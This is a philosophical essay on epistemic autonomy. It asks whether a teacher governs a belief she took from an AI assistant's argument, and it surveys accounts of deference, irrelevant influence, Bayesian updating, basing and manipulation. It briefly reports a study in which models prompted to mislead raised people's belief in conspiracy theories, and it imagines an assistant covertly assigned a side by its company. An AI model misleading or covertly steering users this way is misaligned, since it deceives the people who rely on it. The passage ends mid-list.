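Mele's own requirement is narrower. It concerns free action and moral responsibility, and he states it as a history that a person must not have. Someone does not act freely if all of the following are true:

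- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators then changed them suddenly and radically, without her consent.
- As a result, she either could not bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only by drawing on values that the manipulators had put there.

Nothing that happened in the staff room was this extreme. Mara had no firm view for the assistant to reverse, and it gave her an argument she was free to dispute.

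Mele imagines a woman, Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. He sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own even though she has no past, so he doesn't make the right sort of past a requirement for autonomy. He doesn't commit himself on whether such a being is possible.

Mele's case of Phil is a problem for the view that an implanted belief must spoil whatever follows from it. Phil has held for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, brain surgery gives him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him that credit. But they could give it to him and still think he isn't entitled to be so sure of his new belief. Being responsible for a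 good deed is different from governing one's own beliefs, so arguments about the first don't automatically apply to the second.

A different weakness of Christman's condition is that people vary in what they would reject. A woman raised in a sect that praises indoctrination might learn exactly how it formed her beliefs and be grateful. A snob might disown a sound belief on learning that he got it from his barber. In the staff room, the tired Mara fails the test because she would be embarrassed by how she formed her belief. Her furious colleague passes because she would feel no embarrassment, even though her belief depends even less on evidence than Mara's. The science teacher's result depends on how he would react to learning that the argument came from a chatbot, which doesn't settle whether he would be right to mind.

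### Having reason to defer

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that self-trust, applied consistently, leads people to trust others. Everyone has to trust themselves, but people who use their own faculties will find, she reasons, that others have similar ones and that some use them better. To go on trusting only themselves, they would have to treat their faculties as special just because those faculties are their own. Zagzebski uses "epistemic autonomy" for the self-reliance she rejects and "intellectual autonomy" for the "self-direction in the acquisition or maintenance of beliefs" that she values.

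Her condition for deference resembles the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A person is justified in believing what an authority believes if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons on the question instead of being added to them.

Replacing one's own reasons with an adviser's judgment might work better than weighing the two against each other. Suppose an adviser gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Her client follows her except on 20 questions where he feels sure she is wrong, but she is right on 16 of those. By overruling her he gains 4 correct answers and loses 16, so he finishes with 78. Overruling her would improve his score only if he was right more often than she was on the questions where he felt sure.

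Thomas Scanlon (1972), whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, also allowed an autonomous person to rely on other people's judgement. But he expected her to have independent reasons for thinking the judgement likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Suppose a pastor who has guided a woman well for twenty years tells her that sick children don't need doctors. If his opinion replaces her other reasons, she has no reason left to object, whereas Scanlon would let her use what she knows about sick children. Zagzebski can answer that a conscientious person keeps reviewing whether an authority deserves her trust, and that a statement like this is a reason to withdraw it. That seems right, but the woman is then using her own view of medicine to judge the pastor, so his opinion never entirely replaced her reasons.

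The science teacher meets the requirements of this account. He has a good reason to take Mara's word about scores, and he would stop if she began getting the results wrong. But his reason concerns Mara's record, and the claim came from the assistant, whose record he has never considered. His trust is well placed if Mara checked the argument, but if she was too tired to check it, he is relying on a check that nobody made. He has reasoned equally well in both cases, so he seems equally autonomous, and only the support for his belief is worse in the second. In that case, Mara accepted the claim because she didn't get round to doubting it. This isn't deference in Zagzebski's sense, because she never judged that the assistant was more likely to be right than she was.

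People can also give up some independence for accuracy without deferring to anyone's opinion. Matheson and Lougheed describe Sally, a juror who never sees certain evidence because the judge considers it unduly prejudicial. This makes her more likely to reach the right verdict but less free to weigh all the evidence herself. Sally can at least find out that courts have such rules and why, but Mara couldn't find out the same about her assistant if it left out the case for testing.

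### Managing one's dependence

If everyone has to rely on others, perhaps autonomy consists in doing so well. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood call it "a reasonable, active use of guidance from another", and Nathan King places it between servility, in which a person leaves all her thinking to others, and isolation, in which she ignores what others could teach her. C. Thi Nguyen, writing on expertise, distinguishes several skills this might involve: understanding an argument directly, choosing whom to trust when one can't understand it, and organising the work of specialists who don't understand each other. He thinks these skills conflict, because trusting a specialist means giving up the demand to understand the argument oneself.

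On this account, a person is autonomous to the extent that she has these skills and uses them. This definition still works when people have to rely on specialists. A patient cannot check a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, but she is more autonomous if she asks which of two surgeons has done the operation more often than if she picks the one with the nicer website.

Nguyen also describes when such skills fail. In some fields it takes expertise to recognise an expert, and there is no independent test of competence, such as whether a bridge stays up. A beginner with slightly wrong ideas chooses a teacher who shares them, picks up worse ideas, and uses those to choose the next teacher. She may be careful at every step and still end up further from the truth than when she started.

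In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, J. Adam Carter applies the idea of competence to single beliefs. He starts from Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly put a tiny thermometer in Truetemp's head, which makes him think, correctly, that the temperature is 104 degrees. He accepts the thought without checking. Most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. Some say this is because he has no good reason for his belief, so Carter imagines a deluxe device that also forces him to believe a good reason and to base his belief on it. Others say it is because the belief doesn't come from an ability integrated with the rest of his mind, so Carter imagines a "super-deluxe" device that rewires his mind to integrate the ability. Carter still thinks that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because each device bypasses Truetemp's own use of his faculties.

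Carter adds that it would make no difference if Truetemp had paid for the operation. A driver who chooses to take hallucinogenic drugs is responsible for the resulting crash, but choosing an implant doesn't turn its output into knowledge. Similarly, Mara's decision to open the assistant doesn't settle whether she governs the belief she got from it.

Tweedt quotes Carter's full condition in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book of the same name. A belief fails to be autonomous only if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she can't easily enough give it up. The condition therefore concerns the belief's history as well as the believer's competence. Carter illustrates it with his own Ann and Beth, who both believe that a man called Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, and scientists brainwashed Beth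 into believing it.

Tweedt objects to the clause about giving the belief up. A device could leave Truetemp able to drop his temperature beliefs when he met strong contrary evidence, so the beliefs would satisfy the condition even though Carter says they aren't autonomous. Tweedt recommends deleting the clause and keeping the part about history, which may be the better analysis of Truetemp. But the clause is worth keeping for the study of chatbots, because chatbots don't rewire anyone's brain and an experimenter can test whether a person can still drop a belief.

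In the case where Mara is tired, her belief is still autonomous on Carter's condition, because she would drop it if she saw good figures against it. But she managed her reliance on the assistant badly. Carter counts being in poor shape as one way for a competence to fail, so tiredness may have weakened her competence. Her furious colleague does badly on both counts if anger pre-empted the colleague's judgement and now keeps the belief in place.

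### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows whether each person holds the belief autonomously according to each account. The last row covers Carter's Beth, who was brainwashed into her belief about Tiro.

| | Self-reliance | Endorsement | History | Justified deference | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, having checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mara, tired | No | Yes | No | No | Belief yes, use of the assistant no |
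| The science teacher | No | Yes | Only if he wouldn't mind the chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| The furious colleague | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | No | Yes | No | No | No, if she can't shed the belief |

The choice of account could decide a study's result before anyone collected data. If a researcher asked these people whether they stood by their beliefs on reflection, none of them would show a loss of autonomy, not even Beth. If the researcher instead asked them to defend the claim about scores without help, almost all of them would show a loss, including the science teacher, who has done nothing wrong.

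The accounts also require different kinds of data. To measure self-reliance, a researcher would take away the draft and see whether Mara could rebuild the argument and say where it stops applying. Measuring endorsement requires only an interview, preferably after she has had time to reflect. Christman's condition is more demanding, because the researcher needs a record of how the belief formed and has to see whether the person disowns the belief after being shown that record. Someone who defers with good reason should trust a source more on subjects where it has done well and less where it has done badly, and an experimenter can test this by varying how well the source does on each subject. To measure competence, a researcher would test whether people notice poor advice and whether they give up a belief once its support is gone.

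Endorsement on its own looks like the weakest basis for measurement, since Ann and Beth would get the same result. Self-reliance is a standard that nobody should meet for every belief. Justified deference and competence both allow for ordinary learning, yet the tired Mara still falls short on both because of how she treated the assistant's argument. History is still useful for explaining how someone lost the ability to correct a belief, but Athena's case suggests that a person can have that ability without any particular past.

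### Losing autonomy in one domain

These accounts mostly concern a whole person or a single belief. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) focus on particular domains of a person's life in *Autonomy by Design* (this is Sarah Carter, not J. Adam Carter). They argue that people who use AI to help them make decisions can lose autonomy in the domain where the AI helps and keep it in others. A doctor who has come to depend on a diagnostic system may choose her friends and her politics as independently as before. Not every such loss matters. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if he and the AI now write better code than he used to write alone. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez worry more about people losing control of their decisions and values.

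Their account has a competence part and a history part. The competence part depends on whether people can tell when a tool is failing. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist can see that a patient hasn't held his breath during a scan. An AI system's wrong answers usually look like its right ones, so its user can't tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think. Being able to notice failures matters for J. Adam Carter's theory too. According to Tweedt, Carter allows that a person with an implant could come to know how to do things by using it, given time to learn when it misfires. Daily users of an assistant could presumably learn when it fails, but only if they find out about its mistakes.

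Buijsman and colleagues also collect evidence that skills decline or never develop. In an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024), students gave better feedback on each other's work when an AI tool prompted them. After the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. As Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment didn't look at long-term effects. The decline also doesn't show that the students were worse than if they had never used the tool. Buijsman and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that is closer to Mara's situation, in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. Today's models are much better, so that figure is out of date, but correcting a draft is still a different task from working out what one thinks.

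Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimal condition on the history of a person's values. She must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. They fear that AI systems pass on biases that people can't become aware of. One of their examples is a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people who had classified medical images with the help of a biased AI went on making more errors after the help stopped. This is evidence of lasting influence, but only on one later task, and the participants picked up a mistaken way of reading images rather than a value. Even if they didn't notice the influence, that wouldn't show that they couldn't become aware of it.

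The worry about values is still serious. Buijsman and colleagues think that a lost skill is easier to notice and restore than an altered value, since someone whose values have changed, as Beth's have, may no longer want the old ones back.

A person's surroundings can also restrict her autonomy without changing her mind. NarxCare, an AI system in American medicine, uses a patient's history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for his dog, to estimate whether he might be addicted to opioids. His doctor may know the painkillers were for the dog and still refuse to prescribe him opioids, because doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. She would then have judged his case for herself without acting on her judgment. Finnur Dellsén (2018) argues that epistemic autonomy is better understood as concerning what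 a person accepts, or treats as true, than what she believes. On his view the doctor has lost some autonomy, but she has lost none if autonomy concerns only belief.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own rather than only having them correct the machine's. In a breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan separately, and a woman had further tests if either flagged her scan. This saved work and found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists. The radiologist also kept practicing her skills, because she never saw the AI's answer. Mara could do something similar by writing down what she thinks about testing, and why, before she asks for a draft.

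She may need to do this only for some subjects. She could rely on the assistant for every argument about education policy and still decide for herself which poems to teach, how to handle a difficult class and whether to believe the head teacher. She would probably score high on a general questionnaire about independence of mind. Her colleagues would be right to think that she makes up her own mind, and they believed her about testing partly for that reason.

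## Whether a belief's outside origin counts against it

Mara might trust her own judgement less than her colleagues do if she learned that teachers at a neighbouring school had used a different assistant, and had come away sure that scores show how much pupils know even when a school's standing depends on them. She could put her worry as an argument:

1. She believes her claim about scores only because she happened to use this assistant.
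2. With a differently tuned assistant, she would have believed the opposite just as firmly.
3. Which assistant she used has no bearing on whether the claim is true.
4. So she should be less confident of it.

An outside origin can't by itself be a loss of autonomy, since nearly every belief has one. It could still be a reason to doubt the belief, a possibility philosophers discuss under the heading of "irrelevant influences".

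### Cohen's choice of university

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had the same worry about something he learned as a student. In 1961 he could do his graduate work at Harvard or Oxford. He recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) that he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts.

At Oxford, Cohen learned to distinguish analytic truths from synthetic ones. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, because it is true just by virtue of what its words mean. "All bachelors are tetchy", if true, is synthetic, because its truth also depends on what bachelors are like. In his second year he read a famous article in which Harvard's W. V. Quine denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe something merely because he wanted it to be true. He worked hard at Quine's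 arguments, read articles on both sides and decided that Quine was wrong.

But philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. He thought students in each place were more impressed by the reasons they heard in person, from people they knew. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected the distinction. "And that is disturbing", he wrote, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

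Cohen made a general argument out of such cases. Suppose identical twins grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Each realises that she would hold her sister's religion if they had swapped homes. According to Cohen, someone lacks good reason to believe one thing rather than its rival if she can't justifiably think her grounds are better than the other side's. If the twins can't justifiably think this, their beliefs are irrational, and so are those of a great many other people.

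Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, since we don't normally think such people irrational. He also set a limit to it. A man whose parents taught him that the Earth is round can admit that he would have believed it was flat if they had taught him that. This needn't trouble him, because he has overwhelming grounds for his belief and the flat-earther doesn't. Mara therefore has to work out whether she is more like this man or one of the twins.

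### Causes and reasons

One objection is that this line of thought commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Mara would commit it if she decided that scores must be informative because a machine had told her they weren't. The argument about teachers' time is equally good whatever its source. Her conclusion is more modest, since it concerns only how confident she should be, but it may still confuse the cause of a belief with the reasons for it.

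Boot presses this point in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen with the same title, by distinguishing what first produced a belief from what sustains it now. If upbringing produced a belief but reflection now sustains it, only the reflection affects whether keeping the belief is rational. Hume gave up the Presbyterian belief he had inherited, which shows that people can use reflection to reject what others taught them. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, also separates causes from grounds. If White believes that his friend Tom has a son because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, his memory both explains the belief and supports it. By contrast, Mara's use of the assistant explains her belief but does not support it.

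Boot's distinction matters for the premise that Mara believes the claim only because of the assistant. If she checked the argument against her pupils' essays, she would still believe the claim after forgetting the draft, so the assistant explains only how her belief began. If she was too tired to check, her belief still depends entirely on the draft.

The distinction doesn't answer Cohen's worry. He was writing about beliefs that had survived reflection, and he wanted to know why two people who had both reflected carefully reached opposite conclusions. Boot accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect, and an assistant could shape it too. A draft about lost teaching time reminds Mara of her poetry unit, but a draft about neglected pupils might have reminded her of a class that finally got some help because of its poor results. In either case, she would have checked the draft against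 her experience and found that they agreed.

Ronald Dworkin dismissed the worry in another way, by treating a belief's history as irrelevant. On his view, if Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can count himself lucky that he went to the university that gave him them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own errors. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. She seems clearly right that how someone came by a belief can be evidence about whether they are likely to be correct.

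### Whether another assistant would have persuaded her

The premise that a different assistant would have convinced Mara of the opposite just as firmly is a prediction about what would have happened, and it is plausible. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that leading models raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers prompted them to mislead. Models arguing against the theories were no more persuasive on average, and participants rated the misleading arguments as stronger.

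But very large belief changes were more common when the models argued against the conspiracies, so the truth may have some advantage when people change their minds a lot. An average also can't show that any particular person would have been persuaded in either direction. The prediction fits the tired Mara best. If she had compared the scores with the essays, she would have found the same disappointing essays whichever assistant she used, and a draft defending the scores would have had to explain them.

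### Whether the choice of assistant is irrelevant

Vavova defines an influence on a belief as irrelevant if it affected the belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. The brand of Mara's assistant easily fits this definition, since no fact about the software determines what happens to scores in her school. But some assistants may answer such questions more accurately than others, and if so, which assistant she used is evidence of how likely she is to be right.

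Cohen joked that he might be entitled to his view if Oxford were better at producing beliefs, perhaps because of its architecture. Vavova suggests a more serious version. Suppose students tend to adopt the opinions of charismatic teachers, and Quine was charismatic while his Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, was dull. Cohen would then have some reason to think Harvard students were more likely to be mistaken, and this reason wouldn't depend on who was right about the distinction.

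Mara could look for a similar asymmetry. She might find that one assistant makes fewer mistakes about the subjects she teaches, or that the company behind the other sells test papers. She can't favour her assistant on the grounds that it was right about scores, because whether it was right is what is in doubt.

### Disagreement

The teachers at the neighbouring school disagree with Mara, and perhaps only this should bother her. White thinks that facts about a belief's origin worry us only because they point to disagreement. He considers a version of Cohen's story, which Vavova discusses, in which Harvard has no graduate students but would produce opponents of the distinction if it had any. White grants that Cohen should still be worried, but he thinks this is because intelligent people can make a strong case for the other side, which is again a matter of disagreement.

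Vavova answers that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence that one has made an error, and either can occur without the other. If two people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, one of them has made a mistake, but neither need suspect an irrelevant influence. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same beliefs, nobody would disagree, but people who discovered what he had done would still have reason to doubt those beliefs.

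Her reply matters especially for assistants with very large audiences. If every teacher in the country used the same assistant, Mara might never meet anyone who started where she did and reached the opposite view. On White's account, she would then seem to have less to worry about. But if the assistant was wrong about scores, the widespread agreement would make the mistake harder to find.

### When to be less confident

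If Mara had to doubt every belief she would not have held in other circumstances, she would have to doubt far too many of her beliefs, including her previous tolerance of tests and most of what she believes about history. She would probably also have to doubt the argument itself, since few people encounter it unless they read philosophy.

Vavova uses a thought experiment to show where the threshold lies. You watch a video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reason that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the half that wasn't primed.

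The experimenter knows that somebody might have primed her too, just as she might be adopted without knowing it, but she has no particular reason to think so. You, however, now have a 50% chance of having misread the data. Vavova concludes that learning of an influence matters when it makes error probable, and that the mere possibility of error is not enough.

Under Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle, to the extent that you have "good independent reason to think that you are mistaken ...", where p is any claim, you must "revise your confidence in p accordingly—insofar as you can". Vavova uses "mistaken" broadly, to cover being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as having a false belief. A reason is "independent" if it relies neither on p nor on the arguments and evidence for p. The phrase "insofar as you can" allows for people who learn that something has distorted their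 thinking but can't tell in which direction.

Vavova contrasts this with a more demanding principle, on which people must lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. That leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat without relying on experiences that a brain in a vat would also have. Under her own principle, people can keep such beliefs until something suggests that they are mistaken. You learn nothing new if a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, but you do if she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to make you one.

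Vavova thinks that by this standard the real Cohen probably should have lost confidence. He considered the two universities equally good, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. If the question has an answer, many of those students were wrong, and Cohen had no independent reason to think he wasn't one of them.

Mara can use her check without violating the requirement of independence, even though what she found is evidence for the claim. When she asks how likely she is to have gone wrong, she can count the fact that she checked the claim against her pupils' work in a way that could have turned up evidence against it. That is a fact about her method, and she can appreciate it without assuming that the claim is true. She does have to assess her own performance, but people often have no alternative, as Christensen (2018) notes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*.

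Adam Elga would require less of Mara. As Schechter describes his view in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, people should lose confidence only if the influence made them break their own standards of reasoning, not if it gave them those standards. Suppose the assistant had taught Mara over several years to trust teachers' anecdotes more than statistics, and she then correctly applied that standard to the claim about scores. Elga would let her keep her confidence.

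Schechter objects with two cases. In one, God gives you your standards of reasoning because he wants you to have the correct ones. In the other, he picks them by tossing coins. Elga's view can't explain why it would be more unsettling to discover that you were in the second case. Schechter explains that you would then have no account of why your standards should be any good. He allows a possible exception for our most fundamental rules of reasoning, which we may be unable to doubt rationally, but a preference for anecdotes isn't one of those. So if the company had chosen Mara's preference at random, she should trust it less.

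Most people who use an assistant don't know whether anyone tuned it to take a side. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, uses "gray case" for a situation where learning of an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that a person in a gray case has a reason to investigate further. Mara could ask the assistant to argue for the other side, or look up a study it didn't mention.

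### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' rule can turn this into numbers. Under the rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Mara began with no view about the claim, so her confidence was 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. She assumed that the assistant would argue for the true side of such a question 80% of the time. On that assumption, it was four times as likely to argue for the claim if the claim was true as if it was false (80% against 20%). When it argued for the claim, her odds therefore rose to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence.

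Now she learns that the company assigned the assistant a side by a method unrelated to the evidence, and that the assistant would have argued for that side whatever the truth. The assistant was therefore as likely to argue for the claim if it was false as if it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds return to 1 to 1. If she did no checking, her confidence should fall from 80% to 50%.

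If she did check, she has a second piece of evidence. Suppose she was 60% likely to find higher scores without better essays if the claim was true, and 20% likely if it was false. Finding this triples the odds that the claim is true. Before she learned about the assigned side, her odds should have been 12 to 1, or about 92% confidence. Afterwards they should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

The table also includes the case where she learns only that there was an even chance the company had assigned the assistant a side, as in the pet therapy experiment. If the company was equally likely to assign either side, the assistant had a 65% chance of arguing for the claim if it was true and a 35% chance if it was false.

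| What Mara knows about the assistant | Confidence without checking | Confidence after checking |
|---|---|---|
| It argues for the true side 80% of the time | 80% | 92% |
| There is an even chance that it had an assigned side | 65% | 85% |
| It had an assigned side | 50% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, but several of the conclusions would hold for other numbers too. Someone who learns that a source is worthless should return to the confidence she had before consulting it, and she gains no reason to believe the opposite. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* proves this for any instrument that does no better than chance. If Mara had been 70% confident before she opened the assistant, she should go back to 70%.

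The calculation also assumes that finding the draft convincing gives the tired Mara no further evidence. This is only slightly harsh if models can argue about as persuasively for false claims as for true ones. The check is evidence only because it could have come out the other way. Suppose Mara had merely searched her memory for something that fitted the draft, and was 60% likely to find it if the claim was true and 50% likely if it was false. Her confidence after learning about the assigned side should then be only about 55%.

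Bayes' rule is harder to apply if the influence has damaged Mara's judgement. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a pilot who reads her gauges and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition read such evidence no better than chance. Many philosophers think she should go back to 50% confidence. But before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain does not change how much fuel a given set of readings indicates. A standard Bayesian calculation therefore leaves her confident if the readings do support her conclusion.

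An assistant that has been assigned a side is more like a faulty thermometer, which causes no such difficulty. Mara would be closer to the pilot's position if months of using the assistant had damaged her ability to judge arguments.

### What this means for autonomy

Learning where a belief came from can also raise a person's confidence in it. If careful testing had shown that Mara's assistant argued for the true side of such questions 95% of the time, she could be 95% confident without checking anything, even though the belief would still come from outside her. The belief's origin matters to her confidence because it is evidence, favorable or unfavorable, about how reliable the source is.

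A person can rely on a reliable source and still fail to govern her own beliefs. If Mara was too tired to check the draft and knew nothing about the assistant's record, she would have treated its argument just as carelessly whether the assistant was excellent or had been assigned a side to argue. On the accounts that require a good reason to defer or skill in relying on others, she would fall short in both cases, even though her belief would very probably be true if the assistant was excellent.

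Once she learns that the company assigned the assistant a side, her autonomy depends partly on how she responds. If she lowers her confidence, or rereads her pupils' essays to see whether they support the claim, she is governing her belief well, even though it came from an AI. She is not governing it well if she simply stays 80% confident. The science teacher who took her word for the claim can't respond to this information unless she tells him about the assistant.

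## Reasoned belief, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose Mara does tell the science teacher about the assistant, and he asks whether it influenced her. She might say no, because it was the argument that convinced her. But the assistant gave her the argument, so if the argument changed her mind, the assistant influenced her. She presumably means that it did so in a way nobody should object to, which may be a good defence.

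### Reasons as causes

Mara's answer treats having a reason and being under an influence as alternatives. Many philosophers took a similar view of actions when Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they were sure that reasons could not cause anything. On their view, Gilbert might kneel because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, but his decision would not cause him to kneel. As Davidson recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), one of their main arguments was that causes depend on general laws, which we learn by induction, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without knowing any such law.

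Davidson accepted that explaining an action by a person's reasons doesn't rely on laws the way natural science does, but he held that both kinds of explanation can, and often must, involve causes. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Gilbert had decided to propose, but knelt when he did only because he had dropped a coin. His decision gave him a reason to kneel, but it doesn't explain why he knelt, apparently because it didn't cause him to. Davidson's view is now dominant.

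If reasons can cause beliefs, Mara's beliefs can be both caused and reasoned, so we have to ask how the cause worked. Some influence works through a person's assessment of reasons, as when an argument changes Mara's mind because she sees how it bears on the claim. *Bypassing influence* changes a belief without going through that assessment, as hypnosis might. A *reasoned belief* is one that a person holds because of considerations that bear on its truth, and that is open to change when those considerations change. A single draft can influence its reader in both ways, through an argument she assesses and a confident tone she doesn't notice.

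A reason may also influence someone more or less than it should. Davidson argued in a later essay that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person thinks best. He was explaining why people act against their better judgement, but something similar can happen with beliefs. A juror may know that the DNA evidence is stronger than the eyewitness's testimony and still be swayed more by the testimony.

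### Holding a belief for a reason

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says this link distinguishes good reasons that help to justify a person's belief from good reasons she merely has. The tired Mara knows how disappointing her pupils' essays in the drawer were, which is a good reason for her belief about scores. But she has never connected the two, so that reason doesn't help to justify her belief.

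On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced the belief or now sustains it, in the right sort of way. It is hard to explain what "the right sort of way" means. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

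Persuasion can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Mara follows the assistant's argument and accepts its conclusion because she enjoys feeling clever for having followed it. The argument helped cause her belief by improving her mood.

The encyclopedia describes three repairs. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons, which excludes the argument because Mara's mood comes between it and her belief. But this also excludes some good reasoning. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, her belief in the second isn't based on the evidence, though McCain can still say that the belief depends on the evidence. John Turri requires the reason to cause the belief in a way that shows one of the person's cognitive traits at work, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Ru Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, requires the reason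 to cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. Mara's good mood may be a problem for Ye's account, since Mara felt clever only because she saw how the argument supported its conclusion. Turri's condition seems to handle her case better, because enjoying oneself isn't a way of drawing inferences.

Doxastic accounts drop the causal requirement. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) says that, on these accounts, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on whether it seems to the person to be a good reason. The scalded man's belief about his leg therefore doesn't rest on seeing Sylvia, because he doesn't think that seeing her is evidence about his leg. But young children seem to believe things for reasons before they can think about what counts as a reason. People are also good at finding respectable reasons for what they already think. On the simplest doxastic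 account, the furious colleague's belief rests on Mara's argument as soon as the colleague finds it good, even if she would still hold the belief without it.

Keith Lehrer argued in 1971 that reasoning can justify a belief without causing it. In his example, a lawyer defends a client who is accused of eight murders and certainly committed seven. The lawyer has complete faith in the cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it. The crimes are so horrible, however, that he longs to believe one man committed them all. His faith in the cards overcomes this wish, which the reasoning alone could never do. Lehrer holds that the lawyer still knows his client is innocent of the eighth murder because he has the reasoning, even though it doesn't cause his belief.

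Alvin Goldman replied that when he imagines the cards as the only cause of the lawyer's belief, the lawyer doesn't seem to have knowledge. Marshall Swain tried to satisfy both sides. He proposed that a belief can also rest on a reason that isn't causing it, provided the reason would have caused it if the person had held the belief without the actual cause. In *The peculiar case of Lehrer's lawyer*, Wallbridge (2018) argues that the case is probably impossible. He adds that if it is possible, it has one psychologically plausible reading and one implausible reading, which would explain why philosophers disagree about it.

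Goldman's answer is more useful for studying influence, because a researcher wants to know what would change the belief. If somebody found a flaw in the lawyer's proof, he would still believe in his client's innocence, but if he lost faith in the cards he would stop, even though he still had the proof. Yet he would do very well in an interview that asked him to defend his belief, because he could give a valid argument that he understands and sincerely accepts. The furious colleague might also do well, having heard Mara's argument twice.

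Bondy also describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if, roughly, the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost that reason. This suggests taking the reason away and seeing whether the belief changes, an idea behind some tests that use false arguments. The result can mislead if a belief has more than one support. If Mara checked the argument and also trusts a friend who studies testing, she may keep her belief after losing either reason, even though she held it for both.

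People also forget their reasons. Most of us can't remember how we learned that tigers are native to Asia, but we seem justified in believing it. Mara might check the argument carefully this year and remember only its conclusion in five years. If we asked her about it then, she would sound the same as if she had never checked.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly discuss decisions, but their theories apply fairly easily to beliefs. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. On this view, people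 can take an influence into account, like any other fact, only if they know about it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is done openly. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice can see what he is doing, as anyone could, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of an online marketer approaching thirty who has decided not to have children. She knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway.

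Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator when the buyer sees through him, even though the salesman's behavior is the same. Klenk thinks the test should depend on what the salesman does rather than what the buyer notices. The hiddenness requirement also encourages governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who play them.

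On his own account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

1. He aims for another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
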